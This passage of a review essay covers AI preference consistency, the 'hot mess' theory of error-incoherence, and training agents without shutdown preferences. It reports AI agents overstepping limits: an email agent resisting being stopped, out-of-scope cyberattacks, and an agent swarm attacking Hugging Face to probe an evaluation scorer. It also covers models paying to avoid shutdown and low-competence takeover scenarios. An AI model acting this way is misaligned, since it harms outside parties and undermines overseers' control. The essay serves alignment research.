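This test is strict, because a single small dip fails the whole sequence. Most sequences still rose overall, and knowing the step helped predict choices that Ajayi and colleagues had set aside for testing. The test can also be too easy, because a model that chooses the park over all seven steps every time passes without its sequence ever rising. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1 per cent, but only 58 per cent of its sequences had a statistically reliable trend, the lowest share of any model tested. Some of its passes may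 therefore have come from choices that hardly changed from step to step.

Ajayi and colleagues also tested several models with reasoning turned off and on:

| Model | Sequences passed without reasoning (%) | With reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
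| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5 | 70.7 |

Reasoning made all three GPT-5.4 models more consistent, and the smallest with reasoning was more consistent than the largest without it. But reasoning made GLM-4.5-Hybrid less consistent. Consistency also didn't rise steadily with size, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than both the smaller and the larger version, with or without reasoning.

A model's answers may also be inconsistent because it switches between several rankings. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair of items within four sets of 50: jokes, people whom a runaway car might hit, cities by population and isotopes by half-life. They varied the wording and the order of the options, then tested a stricter form of transitivity. For example, if a model chooses A over B 70 per cent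 of the time and B over C 80 per cent, it should choose A over C at least 80 per cent of the time.

The models broke this rule more often than a single ranking with the same random noise for every item could explain. This was still true when Chawla and colleagues compared only answers to the same wording in the same order. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

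Switching between rankings can produce such a cycle even when each ranking is consistent, as happened when the three directors voted on the company board. Chawla and colleagues report that a mixture of rankings predicted unseen choices better than a single ranking. In the runaway-car dilemmas, they estimated that DeepSeek-R1 14B used the equivalent of almost five rankings, compared with about 2.6 for human respondents.

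This explanation doesn't cover every case. For Gemma 4 31B, the same method found only one ranking in the runaway-car dilemmas, even though the model's answers had failed the stricter test of transitivity. And where a model has several rankings of cities by population, they are presumably competing guesses about facts rather than competing values. A model that keeps the same ranking throughout a task could pursue a steady aim for that long, but one that switches at every step is more like the robot whose aims we redrew. Chawla and colleagues tested only separate choices, so their results don't show which of these happens.

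### Why the results don't contradict one another

All of these findings could be true of the same model. Most pairs of outcomes in a varied list, such as receiving a kayak and an asteroid hitting the Earth, are far apart in value. A model can rank those reliably even if its preferences shift a little from one question to the next. The ladders put options close together, so small shifts can change their order. Averaging over both positions also removes an effect that Wang and colleagues and Buchanan and Foster deliberately count.

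The studies also make different assumptions about noise. Mazeika and colleagues allow some outcomes to have noisier utilities than others. Suppose we take the earlier example, where A and B had average utilities of 2 and 1, and add an outcome C with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. The model should then choose A over B 92 per cent of the time, B over C 63 per cent and A over C only 74 per cent. This breaks the rule that Chawla and colleagues tested, even though there is no cycle and A is still the favourite. Some of the violations that Chawla and colleagues found could therefore fit a single ranking with uneven noise. The choices about the athlete, the executive and the old woman form a cycle, so they can't be explained this way.

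### Do the preferences change what models do?

A model with a perfectly consistent ranking might still not act on it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this by offering models outcomes they had ranked highly as a reward for good work. They first had seven models choose between policies and between saving people of different religions, people of different nationalities and animals of different species. Rankings fitted to some of these choices predicted 94.4 per cent of the rest.

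Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor had promised to fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Zhou and Ackerman wrote two versions of each prompt, one with an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking and one with an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models judged which of the two entries was better, without seeing the promised outcomes.

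If the models were trying to bring about the outcomes they preferred, they should have written better entries for those outcomes. But those entries won 51.2 per cent of the contests that had a winner, which is statistically indistinguishable from half. Zhou and Ackerman found no reliable improvement in any of the 28 combinations of seven models and four kinds of writing.

They also changed other parts of the prompt to check whether the judges could detect better writing:

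| First prompt | Second prompt | Contests won by the first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Promises a preferred outcome | Promises a less preferred outcome | 51.2 |
| Urges the model to do its best | Doesn't urge it | 76.8 |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls the model "skilled" | 61.2 |
| Promises a harmful outcome | Promises no outcome | 40.5 |

Urging the models to do their best reliably improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models could write better and the judges could notice. The writing got worse when the sponsor would fund a harmful outcome, so the models weren't ignoring what the sponsor would fund. Strong encouragement made essays 17 words longer on average, but promising a preferred outcome added only 0.3 words.

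Zhou and Ackerman ruled out some other explanations. Essay quality differed no more between outcomes far apart in a model's ranking than between closer ones. Even offering the chance to save 1,000 human lives didn't improve the essays compared with promising nothing. Letting the models reason before writing didn't help either.

They conclude that consistent choices between outcomes aren't evidence that those outcomes motivate a model. That seems right for the quality of a model's writing, but there are reasons not to extend the conclusion beyond that. The models may not have believed the sponsor was real, and their poorer writing for harmful causes could be a trained reaction to harmful text. A developer might also train a model to work equally hard on every legitimate request, whatever it prefers. The experiment also left out the most capable models because of cost.

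Preferences may also affect which action a model chooses but not how well the model performs it. Zhou and Ackerman mention a 2026 study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, models avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome. They were also more likely to choose the shorter of two tasks when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative. This tendency was stronger in more capable models.

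Seizing power would be a choice of action, so a model's preferences could lead it to do so even if they never made it write a better essay. The most relevant evidence comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who labelled outcomes by how much power they would give an AI. Models moderately favoured non-coercive power, and this didn't change with scale. Larger models were more opposed to coercive power, with some exceptions. Larger models were also more averse to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, much like an agent that wants to keep its present aims.

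The models were answering questions about imagined futures, and Mazeika and colleagues say the answers don't show that current models resist changes to their values. Zhou and Ackerman's result is another reason not to treat such answers as predictions of behavior. A model might say it would dislike having its values changed but do nothing to prevent it. Its stated opposition to coercion is also weak evidence that it would refuse to use coercion if that helped it complete a task.

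### Does consistency make a model more capable?

More capable models tend to have fewer cycles when they choose between varied outcomes or questions. The link is weaker or absent for the professional assignments and the ladders. Even on the Quora questions, where the correlation is −0.67, capability explains less than half of the variation in cycle rates. Cycle rates also differ from error-incoherence, which is how much a model's mistakes vary between repeated runs.

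The correlation doesn't show that inconsistency makes a model less capable, because capability may instead help a model answer consistently. To choose sensibly between two long job descriptions, a model has to read and compare both. A weaker model that loses track and picks the first one will produce cycles, regardless of what it would prefer if it understood them.

Training could also improve capability and consistency separately. GLM-4.5's pretrained version passed 10.1 per cent of the ladder sequences, compared with 79.5 per cent for the hybrid version with reasoning off, though Ajayi and colleagues recorded the pretrained version's choices differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Further training usually makes a model better at following instructions and completing tasks, so capability and consistency could be correlated even if consistent preferences contributed nothing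 to those skills. A correlation is therefore only weak support for the argument that competition pushes AI systems towards consistency because inconsistent ones lose out.

To find out whether inconsistency lowers capability, researchers would have to make a model's preferences inconsistent, change as little else as possible and then measure its skills. They can already change a model's preferences through training. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to share the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. Buchanan and Foster trained a model to have a chosen level of risk aversion. But both groups were replacing one set of preferences with another, and neither was trying to make them contradictory. If a model's ranking of nationalities or policies doesn't affect how well it writes, contradictions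 within that ranking may not affect its writing either.

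## Do capable models fail through inconsistency, and does that make them safer?

A model can rank outcomes with hardly any cycles and still make a different mistake each time it attempts the same task. Some researchers expect such erratic mistakes to remain common as models improve. They conclude that an advanced AI that fails this way, rather than by steadily pursuing the wrong goal, is less likely to carry out a long plan to gain power.

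### Ranking the hot messes

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher then at Google Brain, proposed in 2023 that the more intelligent something is, the less its behaviour fits a single goal. He called this the hot mess theory and tested it by surveying people he knew. Four of them listed AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organisations, 60 entries in all. Five people ranked the entries by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Those ranking coherence were told to judge how well a single fixed utility function could explain each entry's behaviour, how well the behaviour fitted a self-consistent set of goals, and how free it was of self-sabotage.

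Among living things, AI models and organisations alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But these rankings are the opinions of a few people, who disagreed much more about coherence than about intelligence. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum, found the arguments reasonable but too weak to support the conclusions.

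The instructions also mixed having a single goal with having goals that don't undermine one another. A single goal describes a thermostat better than it describes a robot that delivers parcels, charges itself and sweeps the floor, but the robot's jobs needn't undermine one another. The choice of organisations may have created part of the pattern too. An organisation can become well known for being clever or for being single-minded, and one that is neither is unlikely to make the list. The less clever organisations on the list will therefore tend to be single-minded, even if the two qualities are unrelated in general.

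### Splitting an error in two

Hägele, Gema and colleagues, including Sohl-Dickstein, used measurements instead of opinions in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They ran a model on the same task many times and split its error into bias, the distance between the correct result and the model's average result, and variance, how widely the runs scatter around that average.

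$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Suppose three robots have to stop at a mark on the warehouse floor. All three have the same average squared error, but for different reasons:

| Robot | Where it stops, in cm from the mark | Bias² | Variance | Error | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always at +10 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| B | At +2 or +14, equally often | 64 | 36 | 100 | 0.36 |
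| C | At −10 or +10, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |

The last column is *error-incoherence*, which Hägele and colleagues calculate for a set of tasks by dividing the total variance by the total error. Robot A misses the same way every time, as a robot with the wrong target would, while Robot C misses just as badly but has no consistent target other than the mark.

Many results are either right or wrong, such as whether a program passes a test in the coding tasks. If a model fails a test in a fraction $q$ of its runs, its error is $q$, of which $q^2$ is bias and $q(1-q)$ is variance. Its error-incoherence is therefore $1-q$. A model that always fails scores 0, one that fails half the time scores 0.5, and one that fails one time in ten scores 0.9. For multiple-choice questions, the main results use Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another,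 but squared distances gave similar results.

### What happened on longer tasks

Hägele and colleagues ran their main tests in the summer of 2025 on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The models answered general-knowledge questions from MMLU and harder science questions from GPQA. They also repaired real software in the SWE-bench benchmark and answered questions about topics such as their own survival and changes to their objectives. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at nearly every task.

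Errors varied more between runs when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was the most consistent finding, and it appeared in every type of task. On one question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers almost every time. Hägele and colleagues picked this example because it was among the most variable, so it isn't typical, but it shows that a model can lack a settled answer even about its own shutdown.

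Models reason for longer on harder questions, so the length of their reasoning could simply reflect the difficulty. To check this, Hägele and colleagues split a model's attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy.

By contrast, giving the models a larger reasoning budget raised accuracy, and it slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This suggests that length alone doesn't make a model erratic. Uncertainty between several plausible answers may cause both the long reasoning and the varied answers.

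Hägele and colleagues also averaged o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while the bias stayed the same. They note that agents often can't use this method, because actions in the world usually can't be undone and tried again. But an agent could compare several plans before acting, which would make it more consistent without changing what it aims for on average.

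### Does size make errors more consistent?

In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors of both kinds. On easy questions, their remaining errors also became more consistent. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance, so error-incoherence stayed level or rose, although the trend was noisy. Tests with Gemma 3 and Llama 3 gave broadly similar results, except that Llama 3 did not show this rise on the hardest MMLU questions. For Qwen3, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did.

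Hägele and colleagues also wanted to know whether a model that is learning to pursue a goal first finds the right target or first becomes reliable at reaching it. They trained small models to imitate a program that walks downhill on the function

$$f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x-b)^{\top}A(x-b)$$

Here $x$ is a position in four dimensions, $b$ is the lowest point, and $A$ sets the curvature, which is 50 times greater in the steepest direction than in the shallowest. The program took 4,096 steps of equal length from each of 20,000 starting points. The models had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters. They learned to predict the program's next step from its current position, both written as strings of digits.

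Each model followed its own predictions for 2,048 steps, so an early mistake could affect everything after it. Larger models had less bias and less variance, but bias fell much faster with size. Their runs ended close to the lowest point on average, though individual runs still missed it in different directions. The models always chose their most likely prediction, so this variation came from the different starting points, not chance. Hägele and colleagues concluded that the models learned the right objective faster than they learned to keep to it over a long sequence of actions.

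### What the measure leaves out

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026) gave the fullest criticism. Its main objection was that the measure of incoherence is only the share of error that comes from variance, whereas "incoherent" in ordinary English describes a muddled agent. RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It would hardly ever go wrong, but it would count as extremely incoherent because at least 99.9 per cent of its error would be variance. A broken model that gave the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

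RobertM also thought the abstract described the results on model size selectively, since larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones in most experiments. For Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five question groups and rose slightly in the hardest. He gave the downhill experiment almost no weight as a guide to dangerous AI. The small models missed the lowest point because they weren't capable of reaching it, not because they were optimizing for a different target. Some got stuck on the way, which reduced their variance.

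His other complaint was that the paper left out deceptive systems. If a model wanted to gain power later and answered every test question as well as it could until then, its only errors would be unintentional, and they might vary a great deal from run to run. Researchers could not learn anything about its plan from a high error-incoherence score.

One commenter on his post asked whether the link with length was trivial, since models make more mistakes on complex tasks and there is no reason to expect a steady pursuit of wrong goals to increase at the same rate. The link is a real finding about how failures are distributed, because more mistakes don't automatically raise the measure. A model that fails the same five of ten coding tests in every run and passes the rest scores 0, while a model that fails each of the ten in half of its runs makes the same number of errors and scores 0.5. A model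 also scores 0 if the task is so hard that it fails every test in every run.

It's less clear what causes the rise. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question accounts for differences in difficulty between questions, but not for other possible causes. For example, a short argument might support only one of the four answers, while longer arguments could make a plausible case for three. Answers from long attempts would then vary more because of the question, whichever model was answering.

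### The reply and the new name

One of the researchers replied that they agreed with some of these points. He wrote that the word "coherence" had caused confusion because it can also mean making few errors, or making related errors within a single attempt. He suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". Sohl-Dickstein said the revised blog post makes clear that the measure is separate from how many errors a model makes and from how consistent its successes are. *From drift to hot mess failures* also attributes much of the dispute to one word having several meanings.

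Sohl-Dickstein accepted only part of the criticism. He said he would much prefer the nearly flawless model with high variance, because any wrong goal it pursued would differ between copies and over time. He also thought deceptive systems fit the framework, since consistently bringing about an outcome people don't want is a form of bias. That is true if researchers can measure the outcome, but it doesn't help while the system is still behaving well in every test.

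Another commenter gave a better defence of the inference from varied errors to safety. Suppose training produced a highly skilled planner with the wrong goal. It would know which action served that goal best, so it would usually fail its designers in the same way. Varied failures are therefore some evidence that a model isn't such a planner. The commenter called this evidence extremely weak as a guide to much more capable systems. Someone else pointed out that a skilled agent may vary its behaviour on purpose, as a good player does in rock-paper-scissors.

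In the revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues still make the hopeful forecast that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of goals that nobody trained for. Their example is an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown.

Hägele and colleagues make an exception for goals that people train for by mistake. They divide bias into a part that comes from failing to learn the training objective and a part that comes from the objective being wrong. They worry that the second part could come to dominate the error as models improve, because better learning removes the first part and the variance but doesn't correct the objective. For example, a more reliable version of the robot that scans one parcel all day would scan that parcel more steadily. So even if the hot mess theory is right, it offers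 little reassurance about misspecified rewards.

### Long tasks in 2026

If models were too erratic to finish a long task, they would also be too erratic to carry out a long plan to gain power. One of RobertM's commenters found it strange to predict that models will become more incoherent when companies are competing to build systems that stay on task for longer.

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has tracked this ability by estimating models' *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from 2023, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. METR later estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it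 considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

Suppose a model is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task. If its time horizon is $H$, it completes a task of length $t$ with probability $0.5^{t/H}$. On a one-hour task, GPT-4 would succeed about seven times in a million, and Claude Opus 4.5 about 88 times in a hundred (85 if its horizon were 20 per cent shorter). Real failures aren't spread so evenly, but the difference between the two models is too large to depend on that assumption.

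These gains are compatible with the findings of Hägele and colleagues, because a model can fail far less often than its predecessor and still fail erratically when it does. But how often models fail matters more to the hopeful argument than how they fail, because any failure can spoil a long plan, and failures are becoming rarer at any given length. METR's figures don't show whether a model keeps the same aims from one task to the next, because each task comes with its own goal.

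### Inconsistent humans and other species

Advanced AI systems may turn out to be hot messes, with aims that conflict and change, but humans are like this too, and they dominate every other species. In the debate over RobertM's post, one commenter accepted that a nematode worm might be more coherent than a human, and a human more coherent than the first AI that is much smarter than people. But the commenter argued that orcas starting to build a civilisation would be better off living next to the worm than the human, and better off next to the human than the AI.

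Sohl-Dickstein had allowed for this possibility in 2023. He described an agent's effectiveness as roughly its total ability multiplied by the share of that ability it applies coherently. In invented units, an animal with an ability of 10 that applies 90 per cent of it has an effectiveness of 9. A human with an ability of 1,000 who applies only 20 per cent of it has an effectiveness of 200, and so is still far more effective than the animal despite being less coherent.

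The comparison also shows that one group can disempower another without a lasting plan to do so. Farmers who cleared a forest wanted crops and had no particular aim for the animals. The land stayed cleared after the farmers changed their minds or died, just as the robot's stored charge remained when its aims changed.

Still, humans were far more capable than other animals and had thousands of years. An AI about as capable and as inconsistent as a person would face people who already control most resources and can organise against it. The comparison is more worrying for systems far above human ability, or if people gradually hand over control without noticing how much they have given away.

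### Would people stop a moderately capable system?

*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (ASI means artificial superintelligence) argues that people might not organise well. It notes that most AI takeover stories assume a reasonably competent human defence, so the AI has to be brilliant to succeed. In the paper's own scenarios, the AI is only slightly above human level in the relevant fields. It succeeds because governments tell companies to switch off safety measures, companies skip a precaution that would raise costs by 2 per cent, and some people openly help the AI because they find it exciting or profitable.

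Its evidence is a list of careless episodes, including the reversed reward that made GPT-2 write sexual text. In another, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory connected an agent to her email. It began deleting messages and kept going, despite her attempts to stop it, until she ran to her computer. Another agent at Meta posted wrong advice without approval. An employee followed it, and for a time staff could see data they weren't authorized to see.

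These cases support the claim that capable organisations make elementary mistakes. They are much weaker evidence that such mistakes could lead to catastrophe, because people noticed the problems and stopped them. One commenter on the post argued that limited systems are less likely to kill everyone. They said a large disaster might instead leave survivors and damage the laboratories and chip factories that AI development depends on. Another commenter hoped that a near miss would make organisations more careful. The email agent still shows that a system can resist correction for a while without a plan to gain power or even a steady aim.

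### When agents overstep only sometimes

In September 2026, The Next Web reported on tests of GPT-6 Astra by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute ran the tests in simulation, using a pre-release version of the model with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. In 29.2 per cent of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assigned scope. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent of runs.

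If we count each such attack as an error, the formula for right-or-wrong results gives an error-incoherence of about 0.71 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models count as mostly incoherent only because neither oversteps in most of its runs. But an attack on a real target would do the same damage whether or not the model would have repeated it.

Occasional overstepping is also easier to miss. Sohl-Dickstein suggested in 2023 that incoherent systems would be less likely to take people by surprise, because their faults would be obvious throughout development. That is reasonable for frequent faults, but rarer ones can escape testing. If a model oversteps independently in 6.3 per cent of runs, there is about a one in two chance of seeing no overstepping in ten test runs, and about a one in seven chance of seeing none in thirty. A company that ran the model a thousand times in similar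 situations should expect about 63 cases.

Running several copies of the model raises the risk further if any one of them can act alone. As with an agent whose parts disagree, inconsistency between copies protects against this only if the copies can stop one another.

### A lasting aim or only the task at hand?

In an attack from 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), published by OpenAI, attributes the attack to a swarm of OpenAI's agents. A brief METR investigation published the same month found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

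The other 500 or so agents didn't join, but this didn't prevent the attack. Hundreds of agents worked towards a common result over about three days, which doesn't look much like the AI that gets distracted by poetry.

METR judged that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less at stealing the answers. An agent that cared only about its score in this one evaluation would have a reason to find out how the scoring worked, and would have no further use for Hugging Face once the evaluation was over. Explaining the attack therefore doesn't require an aim that lasts beyond the task.

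It doesn't rule out a lasting aim either. An agent that wanted to do well in every future evaluation might have behaved the same way during those three days. The difference would appear in what the agents did once their actions could no longer improve their current score. Agents with a lasting aim would still have a reason to keep their access for later, leave information for future copies or hide what they had done. Agents whose aim was limited to the task would have no such reason and should give up their access if keeping it took any effort.

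If the narrower explanation is right, limiting an AI's aims to the near future would reduce some risks but not others. An agent whose aims end with its task is much less likely to spend months gathering power. But the task may last for days, and during it the agents gained unauthorized access and harmed an outside company. The earlier objection that a short horizon doesn't limit what a fast system can do applies here, if "short" includes several days. Limiting the agents' aims to the next few minutes might have prevented the attack, but it would probably also have made them useless for the evaluation.

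## Can short horizons or missing preferences be built in without losing usefulness?

Researchers can deliberately limit an AI's aims and measure how much capability it loses. Elliott Thornley, who disputed the coherence theorems, wants to train agents that have no preference about how long they keep running. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) propose MONA, a training method that rewards each step separately and relies on an overseer to consider long-term effects.

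### Leaving out preferences about shutdown

A robot has a reason to guard its off switch if it expects to achieve more by staying on, and a reason to press it if it expects to achieve less. Thornley (2024) proved a version of this for agents that meet several ordinary conditions on preference and choice. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* that this theorem and similar ones, including those of Turner and colleagues, assume complete preferences.

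*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents that break this assumption. Such an agent prefers one course of events to another only if it shuts down at the same time in both. The robot may prefer delivering 20 parcels to delivering 15 if it shuts down at six o'clock either way. But it has no preference between delivering 20 and shutting down at six o'clock and delivering 10 and shutting down at noon, and it doesn't treat them as equally good either.

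"Preference" here describes behaviour. An agent prefers one option if it always picks that option, and it lacks a preference if it picks at random. Given a free choice between a short day and a long one, the robot would pick at random and then work as well as it could in the time it had.

Outside a laboratory, the robot seldom gets to pick a day of definite length. It chooses between actions that make an early shutdown more or less likely. For these cases, Thornley derives a further condition from the missing preferences and some other assumptions. If options $X$ and $Y$ could both lead to the same set of lengths, the agent picks $X$ whenever

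$$\sum_{l} u(X\mid l) \;>\; \sum_{l} u(Y\mid l)$$

Here $u(X\mid l)$ is the expected utility of $X$ if the agent runs for length $l$. An ordinary maximiser would multiply each term by the probability of that length. Thornley's agent leaves the probabilities out, so it gains nothing by changing them. An invented example shows the difference:

| Action | Parcels if shutdown is at noon | Parcels if shutdown is at six | Chance of noon shutdown | Expected parcels | Sum without probabilities |
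|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 20 | 90% | 11 | 30 |
| Hide the switch | 9 | 19 | 10% | 18 | 28 |

An ordinary maximiser hides the switch because it then expects 18 parcels instead of 11. Thornley's robot doesn't hide it, because hiding it would mean one fewer parcel however long the day lasts. Cullen and colleagues compare this to how a person might act if they were certain they couldn't affect their chance of dying at any moment.

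If hiding the switch took no time or effort, the two sums would be equal and the robot might or might not hide it. The design therefore protects us only when resisting takes the agent some time or effort, but deceiving a supervisor or copying software to another computer usually does.

### A reward that makes random choice pay

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) designed a reward called DReST ("Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories") to train such agents. Their agents collect coins on a small grid and have a fixed number of moves before shutdown. One cell contains a button that delays shutdown.

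The agent plays the same grid many times in a row, but it can't remember earlier rounds or tell which round it is in. In round $i$, a coin of value $c$ earns a reward of

$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

The fraction $c/m$ is the coin's value divided by $m$, the highest total the agent could collect in a round of the length it has chosen. If the agent can reach a coin worth 2 in a short round and a coin worth 4 in a long one, each coin earns 1 before the other factor applies, so neither length earns more than the other.

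The other factor penalises repetition. The number $a$ counts how many earlier rounds had the same length as this one, $k$ is the number of lengths available, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that keeps choosing long rounds faces these multipliers:

| Long rounds so far, with no short ones | Multiplier for another long round | Multiplier for a short round |
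|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 1.61 |

An agent with a memory could alternate between long and short, but one without a memory can do no better than choose at random. Over two rounds, an agent that always chooses long gets a total reward of about 1.949, while one that tosses a fair coin gets 2.001 on average. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises total reward over more than one round chooses each length equally often and collects as much as it can in each.

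Designers may not know $m$ for a real job. Thornley and colleagues tested whether this matters by leaving out the division and changing the value of one coin. With λ at 0.9, the agents still chose fairly randomly between lengths when one was worth up to ten times as much as the other, so a rough estimate of $m$ may be enough. A lower λ would allow for bigger differences.

They also explain why they don't train agents to prefer an early shutdown. Such an agent might give something up to have someone switch it off, and one way to arrange that is to behave badly on purpose.

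### What the trained agents did

Two scores measure the results. *Neutrality* is the entropy of the agent's choice of length:

$$\text{Neutrality} = -\sum_{l} p_l \log_2 p_l$$

Here $p_l$ is the probability that the agent plays a round of length $l$. With two lengths, Neutrality is 0 if the agent always picks the same one and 1 if it picks each half the time. A split of about 21 to 79 scores 0.75. *Usefulness* is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length of the round:

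$$\text{Usefulness} = \sum_{l} p_l\,\frac{C_l}{C_l^{*}}$$

Here $C_l$ is the average value of the coins the agent collects in rounds of length $l$, discounted for delay, and $C_l^{*}$ is the highest average any policy could reach in such rounds. An agent that takes the 2-coin in every short round and the 4-coin in every long one has a Usefulness of 1.

The first experiments used very simple agents, each trained on a single grid. The agents learned to press the button about half the time and to collect the best coin whether or not they pressed it. They learned this about as quickly as agents with an ordinary reward learned to collect coins. But what they learned may not carry over to other grids.

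Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids, many of them rotated, mirrored or shifted copies, and tested them on 200 grids with designs the agents had never seen. They used two common learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and compared DReST with a reward equal to the value of the coins:

| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
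| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The DReST agents were more useful by this measure, which surprised Cullen and colleagues. On the training grids, the agents with the ordinary reward did better. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from memorising particular grids. If so, an agent with complete preferences might get the same benefit from another source of randomness in training. The result is good evidence that DReST didn't damage the agents' skill at collecting coins, but much weaker evidence that missing preferences make an agent more capable.

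Thornley and colleagues argue that a 21 to 79 split, though uneven, may be close enough to a fair coin. Someone who freely lets a coin decide, even a biased one, would be foolish to give something up to bias it further, they reason, since they could have picked the option they wanted in the first place. They expect training to remove this kind of foolishness from capable agents, but admit that the argument is somewhat speculative.

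### Will language models pay to stay on?

Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on text versions of the grids, each with five possible answers. On 1,000 test questions, the model with the ordinary reward always pressed the button and took the larger coin. The DReST model did this 436 times and took the best short option the other 564 times. It never chose a pointless answer, but it had to train noticeably longer than the ordinary model to perform perfectly.

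They then gave each model a chance to influence a human overseer, which would raise the model's expected reward but reduce the overseer's control. The ordinary model did so 91 per cent of the time and the DReST model 47 per cent. The 47 per cent figure is hard to interpret, because a model that had merely learned to pick answers at random would do so about as often.

*Towards shutdownable agents* (June 2026) describes a later round of the experiments, which deals with this problem. This round used two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and 2,048 training prompts about 40 kinds of task. After training, both models chose the best short option and the best long option almost exactly half the time each, on kinds of task they hadn't trained on.

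The harder test had 500 prompts in which the model could make a long run more likely by accepting a lower score for every run length. The trade always raised its expected score, so an ordinary maximiser would take it. The models had never been trained on choices like these.

| Model | Average probability of influencing shutdown, before | After | Prompts where influencing was the likeliest answer, before | After |
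|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.620 | 0.297 | 59.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.418 | 0.227 | 53.0% | 0.0% |

Both models ended with a probability of paying to stay on well below one half, so they weren't answering at random. Whether the remaining probability matters depends on how people run the model. If it always gives its most likely answer, it will almost never pay. If it samples answers according to their probabilities, Qwen will pay about three times in ten, and over ten independent opportunities it is 97 per cent likely to pay at least once.

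In some control questions, influencing shutdown gave a better score at every length, so an agent of Thornley's kind should have done it. Qwen favoured doing so, but Llama was reluctant. Llama seems to have learned partly to avoid anything connected with shutdown, which would reduce its usefulness more than the intended lesson would. A warehouse robot with this habit might refuse to replace a worn wheel because the new wheel would also keep it running longer.

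All of these tests are short written questions about scores. Thornley defines preference only by choices, so a model that picks each option half the time has no preference by definition, whatever is going on inside it. Zhou and Ackerman found that models' stated preferences had no effect on how well the models wrote, so training a model to show no preference in its answers might also not change how it acts.

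### What such an agent gives up

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad argues that this kind of training makes an agent less capable in a way that the Usefulness score doesn't measure. He describes a game that ends after two steps, or five if the agent presses the button. An ordinary agent presses it and collects more coins, while the DReST agent presses it only half the time. Both score a perfect 1 for Usefulness.

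The loss grows with the value of the extra time. If a short round offers 2 coins and a long one 100, the ordinary agent collects 100 and the DReST agent averages 51. Thorstad compares the DReST agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail for tax evasion, they will be better off if they haven't paid their taxes. That person overlooks that paying makes jail less likely. Similarly, an agent that takes the length of its life as given overlooks what it could do if it lived longer.

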